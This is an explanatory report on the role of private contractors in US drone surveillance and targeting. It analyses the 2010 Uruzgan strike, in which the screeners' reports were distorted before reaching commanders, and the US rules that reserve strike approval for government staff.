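# Private contractors in targeting and surveillance decisions

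## Where do private employees sit in the chain from camera to strike?

Governments have long bought weapons from private firms, and many now also pay firms to supply staff for military and intelligence operations. These employees, called contractors, repair drones, fly some of them, watch the video and help build the files from which commanders choose targets. They work beside uniformed personnel, who answer to military law and are called officers here whatever their rank. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the practice grew with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

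The use of contractors raises two worries. Contractors may have weaker legal duties than officers, looser supervision and less reason to refuse, so mistakes and abuses are less likely to be stopped. A ruler who wants approval for a strike or a surveillance operation might also use contracts to fill posts with people who will give it. How serious either worry is depends on what private employees do during a mission, and above all on whether anyone needs their consent before firing a missile.

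### One mission, step by step

Clanahan (2013), in *Wielding a "very long, people-intensive spear"*, divides a drone mission into six steps, which the military calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The first three steps are surveillance. Operators and analysts search the incoming video for anything that might matter, fix its exact location, and track it, noting the movements of the target and of other people nearby who might be harmed. At the target step, a commander decides whether to use ground troops or a missile, and the attack takes place at the engage step. The aircraft stays overhead so that analysts can assess what the missile hit, whether it harmed civilians, and whether to attack again.

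The usual aircraft is the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that can carry both cameras and missiles. Contractors may do much of the work of getting it into the air, but the employees in these jobs don't approve attacks. Amentum (2025), an engineering firm, announced an Air Force contract worth up to $995 million for Reaper maintenance. HigherGov, a procurement-data site, lists a February 2026 order for Amentum to maintain Reapers in Romania, with an estimated 153 full-time staff.

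A pilot flies the drone while a sensor operator steers the camera and, on armed missions, the targeting laser. Both work from the continental United States, whatever country the drone is over, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet. In 2011, the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* reported that an Air Force pilot commanded every flight and bore formal responsibility for any attack. Since 2015, contractors have filled both roles on some surveillance flights.

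The mission intelligence coordinator sits beside the pilot, or at least on the same base, speaks to the crew by headset, and makes sure they miss nothing important from the analysts. The Los Angeles Times described the crew of only one armed mission in detail, and the coordinator on that mission was military.

The analysts usually work elsewhere, most of them in the Distributed Common Ground System, an Air Force network of centres that runs from Virginia to Germany. The fullest account of their work is *Reaping the rewards*, a 2015 feature by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom. It draws heavily on a contractor whom the reporters call John, who worked at Hurlburt Field in Florida, the headquarters of Air Force Special Operations Command. His unit had three or four people. One watched the video in near-real time. A second, the screener, decided which observations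 to type to the aircraft's crew, and a geospatial analyst checked the images against other data. Contractors may work as video analysts and as screeners, but neither post carries authority to approve force.

The screener types messages into an mIRC chat channel that the pilot and sensor operator can read. The analysts and the coordinator also have a private "whisper chat" for tentative observations. John valued it because, in his experience, an alarming message in the main channel was hard to take back.

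According to the Los Angeles Times, the legal authority to use force lies with the military chain of command or, in a strike by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), with civilian officials who have specific legal authority. The person who gives the order may never see the screener's chat messages. Before the 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, the primary screener worked for the firm SAIC, and the pilot relayed her reports to an Army unit on the ground. A spokesman for the Air Force's intelligence agency told the newspaper that someone in uniform must review any contractor analysis that contributes to a targeting decision.

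Military lawyers, known as judge advocates, advise the commander but do not give the order to strike. In the reporting on contractors, these lawyers appear mainly at an earlier stage. An Air Force spokeswoman told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that judge advocates' rulings define the roles contractors may hold in video analysis, and that Air Force personnel then oversee the work in real time.

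### Counting the private analysts

Much of what outsiders know about the private share of this work comes from that one six-month investigation, now more than a decade old. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Identifying the companies involved in Pentagon drone operations* describes the method. Reporters loaded more than eight million Defense Department transaction records, covering 2009 to 2014, into their own database and filtered them for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance work. They looked up the matching contract documents and filed freedom of information requests for those that weren't online. They also searched LinkedIn and other job sites for advertisements and analysts' CVs. Their account of daily work came from interviews with a dozen military insiders, including former generals, drone operators and analysts.

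The feature counts ten firms, eight whose contracting history the reporters could trace and two that they linked to the work by other means. But its text names eleven in connection with analysis: SAIC (later Leidos), MacAulay-Brown and its partner Advanced Concepts Enterprises, Zel Technologies, Intrepid Solutions, TransVoyant, General Dynamics, Worldwide Language Resources, L-3 Communications, BAE Systems and Booz Allen Hamilton. The method note also describes eleven cases, three of them without transaction data. Either number is a minimum, because CIA contracts are classified and subcontractors' names may be missing from the transaction records.

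Headcounts are harder to pin down, because each one covers a different group.

| Year | Number | Whom it covers | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 202 | SAIC staff inside Air Force Special Operations Command | Contract document, via the Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| 2011 | 187 | Analysts whom the same command required from MacAulay-Brown | Contract, via the Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
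| 2011 | 165 | Civilians analysing video and other intelligence for the same command | Command statement to the Los Angeles Times |
| 2011 | 450 | SAIC staff analysing video for that command and other units | SAIC job advertisement, via the Los Angeles Times |
| 2015 | over 370 | BAE Systems staff in video analysis | The firm's description of itself, via the Bureau of Investigative Journalism |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. Some analysts changed employer when MacAulay-Brown took over the special operations work from SAIC, and when Zel took it over from MacAulay-Brown in 2015. Zel's contract called for fewer analysts overall but more imagery specialists, over 100 of them according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars* (2015).

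A rough figure for the whole workforce comes from the number of patrols. A combat air patrol means continuous 24-hour coverage of one area, and the Mitchell Institute (2021), an aerospace think tank, puts the number of drone patrols at four in 2004 and 65 in 2014. David Deptula, the general who had overseen the expansion of Air Force surveillance, estimated in 2010 that an average patrol needed 30 video analysts. So:

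30 analysts × 65 patrols = 1,950 analysts

The calculation applies a 2010 ratio to a 2014 fleet. It estimates what the patrols required, which may be more than the Air Force had.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that about one in ten people processing this intelligence for the Air Force was a government civilian or a contractor, so the contractor share was below a tenth, by an unknown amount. John's guess for Hurlburt Field was about an eighth. A tenth of the 1,950 is 195, barely more than MacAulay-Brown's contract alone required and far fewer than BAE claimed to employ. The most likely explanation is that the figures count different groups. The firms also served the Army, the Marines and the intelligence agencies, and not every analyst in the MacAulay-Brown contract watched video. On either estimate, contractors were a minority in the Air Force's own analysis centres. The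 estimates don't show how often a contractor was the screener, which matters more.

### Contractors at the controls

In 2015 private employees also began flying military drones. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force hires civilian drone pilots for combat patrols; critics question legality* (2015) reported that contractors were flying two Reaper patrols a day. Aviation Unmanned, a small Texas company, supplied pilots and sensor operators for government-owned aircraft. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, leased the Air Force a drone together with its crew. The head of Air Combat Command said that these crews could not fire missiles or mark targets with a laser. The Pentagon planned to expand the arrangement so that contractors would operate about ten of 90 patrols by 2019, for surveillance only, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

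Later contracts came closer to buying the whole service. The War Zone's *It’s Official, Contractor-Owned MQ-9 Reaper Drones Will Watch Over Marines in Afghanistan* described a 2018 deal under which General Atomics owned, flew and maintained unarmed Reapers. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Teams with SMX to Win ARIES Task Order* (2022) announced six company-owned, company-operated Reapers for US Africa Command, as part of an order worth an estimated $2.3 billion that could run to 2029. Under the same order, Metrea (2022) undertook to supply crewed surveillance aircraft and AEVEX, another contractor, undertook to place intelligence analysts in several African countries, so one private team can both collect the video and interpret it.

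In 2015 the Air Force limited contractors to surveillance flights, but Africa Command has since described a looser limit. In 2020 it told the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists whose findings The Elephant (2020) republished, that a contractor may operate an armed drone and make technical choices, such as its route, but a member of the military must choose the target and decide to fire.

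The same investigation traced private surveillance planes to Manda Bay, an airstrip in Kenya where militants killed two contractors and a US soldier in January 2020. Reporters compared flight-tracking data with the places and dates of airstrikes in Somalia. A contractor-owned Gulfstream jet circled a small area west of Mogadishu on 1 and 5 February 2019, and US strikes hit places under its flight path on 6 and 11 February. It returned on 9 March, two days before another strike nearby. The jet's sensors probably contributed to the strikes, though flight paths cannot show what the crew recorded or who used it. A job advertisement from AEVEX, which also operated aircraft there, is more direct evidence about roles. The company sought analysts to establish "patterns of life", write target descriptions and assess battle damage, tasks that belong to both the early steps of the strike chain and the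 last.

Private surveillance flights have continued. Vanguard's *US conducts surveillance flights over Nigeria after Trump’s threat* (2025), relaying Reuters, reported that an aircraft of the Mississippi firm Tenax Aerospace was flying US intelligence missions over Nigeria from Ghana. Metrea aircraft spent months over the US southern border in 2026, and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security would not elaborate on the flights, according to Oklahoma Voice's *Military contractor aircraft surveil Arizona’s southern border for undisclosed mission* (2026). In the French trade press, Intelligence Online's *Des avions de surveillance liés au gouvernement américain* (2026) says that a private company appears to operate surveillance jets that observers identified around strikes on suspected drug boats off Ecuador. The African contracts may no longer show where the drones are, since a commentary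 in Black Agenda Report, *Is It Bad News That U.S. Drones Will Be Pulled Out* (2026), says the United States is moving its Reapers from Africa to Latin America.

We found no headcount of contractor analysts for 2025 or 2026 to compare with the 2015 figures. CorpWatch, a group that monitors corporations, wrote in its undated report *Drone, Inc* that it knew of no official system for tracking the firms' roles. It estimated that the Air Force's analysis network alone used about 70 subcontractors.

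### Approving, advising and informing

People in the strike chain may approve an attack, advise on it or supply information for it. An attack cannot go ahead without an approver's consent. Advisers tell approvers what the evidence means or what to do about it. Others supply information, such as a position, an image or a chat message about what a man is carrying. American rules reserve approval for officers and authorised officials. Contractors routinely supply information, and some of them advise. One analyst told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that experienced contractors often serve as a leader's "right-hand man" because they know the subject better than officers who change posts every few years.

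Charles Blanchard, the Air Force's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013, made his own distinction between informing and advising. He was comfortable with some contractors being among the many people watching a target, but uneasy about a contractor telling the commander where the target was, unless the data were clear enough for the commander to confirm it. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a screener who types that an object is a weapon has already interpreted the picture. Another analyst said that video analysts could, in some circumstances, tell the crew to abort. That is close to a veto, but a strike can go ahead without the analyst's consent, and John said that in fast-moving moments the crew would leave the screener out altogether.

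In the American strike chain, then, comparing contractors with officers mostly means comparing people who inform and advise. They can be compared on duties, oversight and willingness to refuse. Duties concern what law a contractor answers to for a careless or dishonest call, and whether an officer in the same job answers to more. Oversight differs because an officer's commander can discipline him directly, whereas the government deals with a contractor largely through the firm and its contract. Willingness to refuse depends on what each of them stands to lose by objecting or walking out. A refusal by an approver stops the strike, but when an analyst refuses, the commander loses one reading of the video and may still have others.

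## How much can an analyst without authority shape a strike?

The best-documented example of a contractor's influence on an attack is the strike that killed civilians in Uruzgan on 21 February 2010. The primary screener, who worked for SAIC, had no authority over the strike and no direct line to the Army captain who ordered it. Her reports still reached people well beyond those she dealt with directly, and investigators later asked how the military had used them and whether her employer's interests had affected them.

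Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation for the US Army and interviewed more than 50 witnesses, according to CorpWatch. The Pentagon later released a redacted file of over 2,000 pages. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the military's record of the drone crew's conversation and radio traffic, but the screeners' chat log is not public. Most of what we have of the log comes from a printout that an intelligence specialist read aloud to McHale's team. The geographer Derek Gregory used the whole file for a series of essays in Geographical Imaginations. *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes the inquiry, and *Under Afghan Skies (3)* follows the hours before the strike almost minute by minute.

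### Suspicion before the first report of a child

A dozen US special forces soldiers and about 50 Afghan troops and police had flown to the village of Khod before dawn to look for a bomb factory. They could not start searching until 06:15. While they waited, they overheard radio messages calling Taliban fighters together for an attack. Shortly before 05:00 an Air Force gunship found vehicles five or six kilometres to the north.

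The team's air controller, who spoke to the aircrews for the ground commander, answered that the vehicles were "bad". By 05:12, before the argument about weapons and children began, he was saying that they needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone with them. But he reminded the pilots that they first had to identify a legitimate target.

The passengers were villagers, most of them from the Hazara minority, which the Taliban had long persecuted. Some were looking for work in Iran, and others were students or had medical appointments. They were travelling together for safety. The ground commander could not see them. His team had left behind the portable receiver for the Predator drone's video, so he depended on what its pilot, in Nevada, told the air controller.

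### From the chat window to the radio

According to the Los Angeles Times, the primary screener was a contractor, but the six analysts she oversaw were enlisted personnel, one of them her husband. Gregory names her employer as SCRC, probably in error. The commander at Hurlburt Field added staff during the night, and it is unclear who employed them.

The table lists the screeners' main messages, as Geographical Imaginations reports them, and shows whether the pilot passed each one on. A "military-aged male" is a man or boy the observers judged old enough to fight.

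| Local time | What the screeners reported | What the pilot told the air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A possible weapon on a military-aged male in the pickup | A possible weapon, "possible rifle", almost at once |
| 05:36–05:37 | At least one child near an SUV, helping to load it | Nothing yet |
| 05:38 | Two children at the SUV | Two "possible children" |
| 05:40 | A man helping a child into the back of the SUV | At 05:41, possible use of human shields |
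| 07:10 | The vehicles appear to be leaving the area and are too far away to be flanking the troops | Nothing |
| After 07:30 | 21 military-aged males, no females, two possible children | The same, then "early teens" when the controller asked about age |
| Soon afterwards | Only one adolescent | Only one adolescent |

The crew treated these reports differently. The report of a possible weapon matched what the pilot and sensor operator thought they had seen, and the pilot relayed it immediately. The report of a child annoyed them. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot wanted to know why the screeners were so quick to call children but not a rifle. When he passed the report on, he seems to have added the word "possible" himself, since none of the messages read from the printout contained it. The specialist who read them maintained that such calls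 were always tentative. The pilot explained that he said "possible" whenever the crew was unsure of a screener's call.

The 07:10 messages mattered more. Two fighter jets had just flown over, and the convoy had turned west. It might have been leaving, or it might have been circling round to attack the troops from the side (flanking). The screener, who had been following its route on a digital map, talked it over with one of her video analysts and typed that the vehicles seemed to be evading the area. The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. She then wrote that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking, and he attributed the turn to the jets. She did not know that her view never reached the air controller.

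The pilot told McHale's team that he had made the safest call for the soldiers on the ground. A separate Air Force review concluded that he had acted responsibly, because his job was to report where the convoy was and which way it was heading, and the ground commander's was to interpret the movement. The pilot's earlier reports weaken that defence. He had already told the controller that people near the vehicles were moving "tactically", and had reported possible human shields without asking the screeners. He passed on these interpretations, which made the convoy look dangerous, but withheld one that made it look harmless.

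One of McHale's investigators counted 13 passages in which the crew had modified the screeners' assessments. The crew's squadron commander protested that the crew had grumbled only over the intercom and that the air controller had been keener on a strike than anyone in Nevada. He had a point about the controller, who had wanted to destroy the vehicles from the start, but he was less convincing about the intercom, because the crew's doubts affected what they said over the radio. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) concluded that the drone personnel had ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was something other than an attacking force.

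Sustainable Security's *Expanding Contracting* says, more mildly, that the crew ignored ambiguities in the screeners' assessments. That is true of the assessments of weapons, but it doesn't fit the early reports of children, which were plain enough, or the second message about flanking.

The screeners made mistakes too. The count that reached the ground included no females, although there were women in the convoy. The camera had mostly followed the pickup, whose passengers were all male, while the women and children were in the vehicles behind. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took it as a sign of the Taliban. The primary screener later told McHale that she had also found it suspicious, because she had been trained to associate prayer with a coming attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, she also changed "children" to "adolescents" after deciding that they looked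 between 7 and 13 years old, though few people would call a seven-year-old an adolescent. The crew had been pushing for an older age since the first report, but it is unclear whether that influenced her.

### The decision and the deaths

The ground commander had his own reasons to expect an attack. His outposts reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a warning, and a late intelligence report suggested that the convoy was about to join other fighters. He thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, but it had been moving away. McHale's team put the vehicles about 5.5 kilometres from the troops when they were first seen and 15 kilometres away when the missiles hit.

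Staff at his headquarters in Kandahar were coming to the opposite conclusion. Captain Brad Cowan, the military lawyer there, arrived shortly after 08:00, having read a printout of the chat on his way. He advised that there weren't sufficient grounds for a strike, because the convoy was driving away and he saw no hostile act or intent. He gave weight to the screeners' reports of children because he reasoned that, with such a poor picture, anyone who looked like a child must be quite young. A more senior colonel at Bagram was pressing for a strike by telephone, but the Kandahar staff decided to send helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them.

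The ground commander didn't know about that plan. He cleared two Army helicopters to attack at 08:43. According to an account quoted on a personal blog, Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015), their crews heard about three weapons and 21 military-aged males, but nothing about adolescents or children. If that is right, even the softened version of the screeners' warning didn't reach the crews.

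The number of dead is still disputed. The Los Angeles Times reported at least 15 deaths, while U.S. Forces Afghanistan gave "up to 23" killed and 12 injured. Survivors also count 23 dead, according to David Swanson, writing for the antiwar group World Beyond War. Geographical Imaginations reports that the Army made 23 payments of $5,000 each to bereaved families. The payments make the higher figure more likely, but they reflect the claims the Army accepted, which may not match the number of people killed. CorpWatch lists two boys under five among the dead.

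Besides the drone crew, McHale faulted the command posts for failing to analyse the information they had and to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. The special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more junior ones. Because his was an Army inquiry, McHale could not recommend discipline for the Air Force crew, so he called on the Air Force to investigate them.

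### Did it matter that the screener worked for a firm?

The Army's special operations command told McHale that contractors had a "potential conflict of interest" in analysing drone video, because they might avoid definite calls for fear that a mistake would expose them to liability or harm the contract. The command was not neutral, since it was responsible for some of the soldiers McHale criticised, but its concern was reasonable. A commander needs an analyst who is sure of seeing a weapon or a child to say so, and a nervous analyst may type "possible" to be safe.

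The screener's testimony gives the command some support. She said she had to be "100 per cent OK" with any assessment she made, and she expected her employer to step in and correct her work if the Air Force complained about it. The crew's squadron commander complained that the screeners were reluctant to commit themselves.

Such caution is dangerous if it makes an analyst hesitate to report children, because that makes a strike more likely. Hesitating to report weapons makes a strike less likely. That night, the screener's team was guarded about weapons, which it couldn't make out on the video, but at first quite definite about children. It also contradicted the crew about the convoy's direction, which an analyst mainly worried about the contract would have had little reason to do. The later change to "adolescents" is more troubling, but nothing in the published testimony connects it to her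 employer.

McHale rejected the command's argument. He accepted that a contractor has a corporate interest separate from the military's, but in this case he found "no action or inaction by screeners that negatively influenced the engagement". The evidence supports him on the main points. The screeners' most useful warning never reached the ground commander, and the crew was responsible for that.

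McHale's finding is harder to reconcile with the report of "no females", which was wrong and did reach the air controller. He may have blamed the poor video and narrow view rather than the people watching, which would be fair, but an honest error can still influence a strike. Others have been harsher on the screener. Gregory describes Clanahan's article on drone contractors as a "desperate attempt" to shift responsibility to her.

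### How analysts describe their influence

John, the contract analyst at Hurlburt Field, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2015 that anything a screener typed would be "interpreted in the most hostile way". He compared himself to a citizen who phones the police about a dangerous man. The caller can't arrest anyone, but officers arrive ready for a threat because they trust the call. John said he therefore tried to play safe, because an innocent person might die if he was wrong. An analyst can be cautious for reasons unrelated to the contract.

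The Uruzgan strike supports his point uncomfortably well. When the screeners reported a child helping the men load an SUV, the pilot remarked that helping them meant the child was guilty. He briefly treated a report that should have cast doubt on the target as evidence against the child.

John said crews tended to leave out the screener in fast-moving moments because the analysts' video was slightly delayed, but that doesn't explain what happened in Uruzgan. The Predator watched the convoy for more than three hours, and another 90 minutes passed between the flanking message and the order to attack. There was time to pass the message on, but the crew didn't believe it.

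The analyst who said that he and his colleagues could call for an abort thought they had more say. He told the Bureau that even after a commander had authorised force, they confirmed that the crew had the right target. But an analyst can call for an abort only if she knows that a strike is coming, and the Uruzgan strike took the screener by surprise. She could not speak to the ground commander, and she told McHale that it was not her job to second-guess military commanders.

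Some of the Bureau's analysts argued that contractors were often better at the work than the airmen beside them. One said most contractors were at least in their mid to late twenties, while airmen came straight from high school. Another complained that many younger analysts treated the job as a game. Experience probably helps, since an analyst who has seen hundreds of men carrying tools is less likely to mistake a spade for a rifle. However, the analysts making this claim were contractors themselves, and the Bureau had no error rates to test it.

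### Uniforms and routes

An analyst without authority could influence decisions in Uruzgan, but how much depended heavily on the route a message took. The report of a weapon was passed on because the crew already believed it. The reports of children reached the ground commander in a weaker form, relayed by people who doubted them. The lawyer in Kandahar read the same reports on paper, without the crew's commentary, and they helped persuade him that a strike was unjustified.

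Being in the military didn't guarantee that someone's advice would reach the commander either. Cowan was an officer whose job was to give legal advice, and his headquarters had acted on it, but the ground commander attacked without knowing about it. The Predator crew, who did the most to distort the screeners' reports, were all military and subject to military law. These events offer little support for the view that contractors are the weak point in the strike chain.

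This case does not establish that contractors are generally as reliable as officers. One of the screener's video analysts agreed with the screener about the convoy's direction and complained that the crew was quick to disregard the team's assessments. But the enlisted analysts worked under her, so this is hardly an independent comparison. Nobody knows whether the crew would have listened to a primary screener in uniform, or whether one would have argued harder.

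Relying on the Uruzgan case also skews the answer. The strike is well known because it went wrong and a court challenge forced the release of the file. When a screener's message persuades a crew to hold fire, there are no deaths to investigate and probably no public record. A fair test would compare screeners who were contractors with those who were airmen across many missions, looking at how often their calls proved wrong and how often crews changed them. The military's chat system keeps a written record for such reviews, so the Air Force may already have the data.

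## Which decisions must government staff make?

American law reserves certain decisions for government staff but lets private firms do much of the work that informs those decisions, which is why the Air Force could use a contractor as its primary screener over Uruzgan. Lawyers call the reserved work an inherently governmental function. Congress, the White House and the Pentagon have each described it slightly differently.

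### The rule and its texts

The Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* gives the basic definition, which comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998. A function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. This is close to circular, since it reserves for federal employees whatever functions ought to be reserved for them. The Act's examples are more helpful. Inherently governmental functions include decisions that significantly affect people's life, liberty or property, but not gathering information for officials or giving them advice. The decision to launch a drone strike is plainly about someone's life, while most of a screener's work looks like gathering information.

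In a 2025 Supreme Court brief, the campaign group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington said the ban exists because officials swear an oath and must follow ethics rules meant to keep private interests out of public decisions, while a firm deals with the government at arm's length and has its own interests. The group was arguing one side of a case about immunity from lawsuits, but its explanation is reasonable.

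In Policy Letter 11-01, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), part of the White House budget office, kept the 1998 wording and attached a list of examples to make the definition usable. The final version added "All combat" to the list, along with security work in some situations connected with combat. The list had 24 entries, according to *OFPP Issues Final Guidance on the Performance of Inherently Governmental Functions*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

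About 30,000 people had sent the office a form letter asking it to reserve much more work for government staff, including all intelligence activities and the repair of weapons. About 240 sent a different form letter, worried that managers would stop using contractors where they were useful. The office did not add intelligence activities as a whole. If it had, contractors in the Air Force's analysis centres would have had to leave or become government employees.

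For work that isn't on the list, officials apply two tests, which the Congressional Research Service (2011) calls the "nature of the function" and the "exercise of discretion". Under the nature test, government staff must perform certain acts, such as arresting someone, however little choice the acts involve. Under the discretion test, they must also do any work that lets a person commit the government to one of several courses of action without clear guidance or meaningful review. A contractor may still develop options, provided an official makes the choice and can overrule the contractor.

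Contractors may do other sensitive work under conditions. Work is "closely associated" with a governmental function when a contractor doing it might intrude on an official's decisions. An agency must give special consideration to using its own employees for this work, and must supervise any contractors closely enough to stop their role from growing. Work is "critical" when the agency needs it to keep control of its mission. Contractors may do it if the agency has enough trained employees to understand and check the work, and to cope if the firm defaults.

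Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, work from a purchasing rulebook called the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its list of functions reserved for government staff includes commanding military forces and, in the current rewrite, *FAR Overhaul*, "Directing and controlling intelligence and counter-intelligence operations". Combat has no entry of its own. The Department of Energy's *Policy Flash 2015-31* (2015) gave that department's staff interim guidance because the FAR had not yet been updated to match the 2011 letter, and the rewrite still doesn't match the letter on combat. The list is explicitly incomplete, so this omission doesn't allow firms to fight, but an official who consults only the FAR won't find an explicit ban on contracting out combat.

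The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) began in 2025 under a presidential order to simplify federal purchasing. On 15 August 2025 the FAR Council released its new text on acquisition planning, which contains the ban, according to Schwabe's *FAR Council Issues Revisions to Parts 7, 24 and 44*. The ban hardly changed. In the FAR's *Subpart 7.5* (2026), the official text as of March 2026, contracts "shall not be used for the performance of" inherently governmental functions; in the rewrite they "must not be used to perform" them. In June 2026 the council proposed moving the passage to the part of the FAR on service contracts, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

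Another proposal, which could matter more, would make parts of the regulation that no statute requires expire unless the council renewed them. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* says they would expire after four years, while Wiley says five. The 1998 definition is in a statute, but the FAR's list of examples may not be required by one, in which case it could expire.

Military contracts must also comply with the Pentagon's Instruction 1100.22 on "workforce mix", the division of work among troops, civilian employees and contractors. The Department of Defense (2017) amended it in December 2017. The Pentagon reserves combat operations for the military, which seems to rule out its own civilian employees as well as contractors. Kels (2016), in *Contractors in the “Kill Chain”?*, quotes the Pentagon's definition of combat operations as "deliberate destructive and/or disruptive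 action" against another government's forces or "other armed actors".

### Six tasks in a drone strike

The procurement office advised agencies to classify individual activities, because a single function may include some work that only officials can do and some that anyone can do. The rules divide the work of a drone mission roughly as follows.

| Task | May a contractor do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
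| Flying an armed drone | Doubtful | Routine flight may be allowed, but positioning the aircraft for an attack is hard to separate from combat |
| Releasing a weapon | No | It is combat |
| Screening video | Yes, with safeguards | It supplies information, but comes close to the decision and is probably critical |
| Nominating a target | Probably, if an official makes a real choice | It is formally a recommendation |
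| Estimating civilian harm | Yes, for the estimate itself | An official must judge whether the harm is acceptable |
| Approving a strike | No | It commits the government to using force |

The discretion test alone isn't enough to stop contractors from releasing weapons. A pilot who fires on an order has little discretion, so a firm could supply that pilot under the test. The nature test reserves firing the weapon for government staff. The same reasoning applies to the sensor operator who holds the laser on the target to guide the missile.

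Flying an armed drone is the least settled of the six. Africa Command's looser limit lets a contractor operate an armed drone as long as the military decides to fire. That satisfies the discretion test but is harder to reconcile with "All combat", because a pilot who lines the aircraft up for a shot is taking part in the attack. It would be easier to defend if the contractor flew the drone to the area and a military crew took over before any attack.

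The military has blurred the line between government and contractor work before. Clanahan notes that early in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, it didn't have enough trained people to maintain and operate drones, so contractors made up most of the teams deployed to do so.

A contractor can estimate civilian harm by working out how many people are probably in a building and how far the blast will reach, but an official has to decide whether the expected deaths are acceptable for the target. The estimate may still be the main factor in that decision, since a commander might approve a strike expected to kill two civilians and reject one expected to kill ten without being able to check either figure.

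The wording on intelligence is harder to apply. A manager who decides which valley to watch is directing an operation, while a screener who asks the crew to zoom in on an SUV is also giving direction but probably not directing an "operation". The FAR's section on governmental functions contains no definition that separates the two. This uncertainty matters most when private teams both fly the aircraft and interpret the video, as they can under the contracts in Africa, because officials may then direct the work only in general terms.

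The FAR also allows only government staff to lead military personnel in combat support. During the Uruzgan mission, a contractor oversaw six enlisted analysts. This arrangement was probably lawful if she only checked their observations and passed them on, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule if she gave them orders.

The Pentagon might have more trouble meeting the safeguard for critical work than complying with the ban. Contractors were a minority in the Air Force's own analysis centres, so the service could probably have kept going without them. But Air Force Special Operations Command once relied on a single firm for a large group of analysts. To meet the safeguard, it needed enough analysts of its own to keep control if the firm failed, and it is unclear whether it had them.

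### Combat and the rest of the kill chain

Clanahan considers each function of the drone mission separately. He writes that few people regard aircraft repair as inherently governmental, and official policy allows firms to repair weapons systems. He wants the military to keep the "offensive combat functions". Between these, he sees a dispute about which functions belong in the kill chain. Many people in the drone business think that contractors play important roles but remain outside it. Clanahan asks whether the kill chain includes only the person who releases the missile, or also those who support combat and help to direct intelligence.

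Judging each function separately avoids treating a mechanic and a missile operator alike. But each task may be acceptable for contractors on its own even when a firm's employees find, fix and track the same man and an officer joins only at the end. The 2011 letter has the same problem because it encourages agencies to break work into small activities.

Under the law of war, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack while doing so. Clanahan writes that international law prohibits such participation. Kels, an Air Force reserve lawyer, says it does not, although these civilians lack the combatant's privilege, which protects soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts of war. Whichever is right, direct participation covers more activities than the Pentagon's definition of combat does. A contractor can therefore take a direct part in hostilities while doing work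 that the government may lawfully contract out.

This is awkward for the analyst, because an enemy might treat her as part of the fighting while the Pentagon's buyers might treat her as support staff. But Kels is right to separate the rule on whom an enemy may attack from the rule on who may use the state's power. Evidence that a screener takes a direct part in hostilities would be a good reason to warn her of the risks, but it wouldn't show that the Air Force had contracted out a governmental decision.

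Franklin (2016) observes in *Private Intelligence Contracting in Syria* that people have long debated whether contracted intelligence analysis breaks the 1998 Act. On the wording alone, the Pentagon has the better case that it does not, at least while the analysis remains advice that an official is free to reject.

### When an officer adopts a contractor's judgement

The ban mainly concerns who makes the decision, so an officer who approves a strike formally complies even if he accepted a contractor's opinion without examining it.

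Charles Blanchard, the former Air Force lawyer, accepted having some contractors among the many people watching a target. The others may catch a contractor's mistake, but they are less likely to if they see only the contractor's summary or defer to her because she has done the job longer. They are even less likely to if most of them work for her firm.

Laura Dickinson, a law professor, worries that military personnel may defer to contractors. In Just Security's *Drones and Contractor Mission Creep*, she describes an incident in Najaf, Iraq, in 2004. A 25-year-old Marine corporal, who may have been the only American there in uniform, had come to install communications equipment at a building guarded by armed contractors. When a crowd outside appeared to turn violent, he seems to have asked the older, more experienced guards what to do. Accounts differ, but Dickinson doubts anyone could say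 with confidence who was supervising whom.

A drone strike usually involves more officers and a clearer chain of command than that, so the comparison is loose. Her concern still applies to video analysis, where officers may "lean" on contractors who know the work better than they do. Dickinson has also argued that a high enough ratio of contractors to government staff would make the ban on contractors making targeting decisions meaningless. Officers would still approve every strike, but there would be too few of them to question the advice they received.

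The FAR contains a partial answer. Before an agency invites bids, an official must determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. The official should emphasise how far the circumstances "restrict the discretionary authority, decision-making responsibility, or accountability" of the people who will use the contractor's work. Read broadly, this wording covers an officer who has no practical choice but to accept a contractor's interpretation of the video.

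The official makes this assessment from a description of the work, before any mission takes place, so it can't account for how much an officer will depend on contractors on a particular night. For example, a contract for video analysts couldn't have shown that the ground commander in Uruzgan would be unable to see the video.

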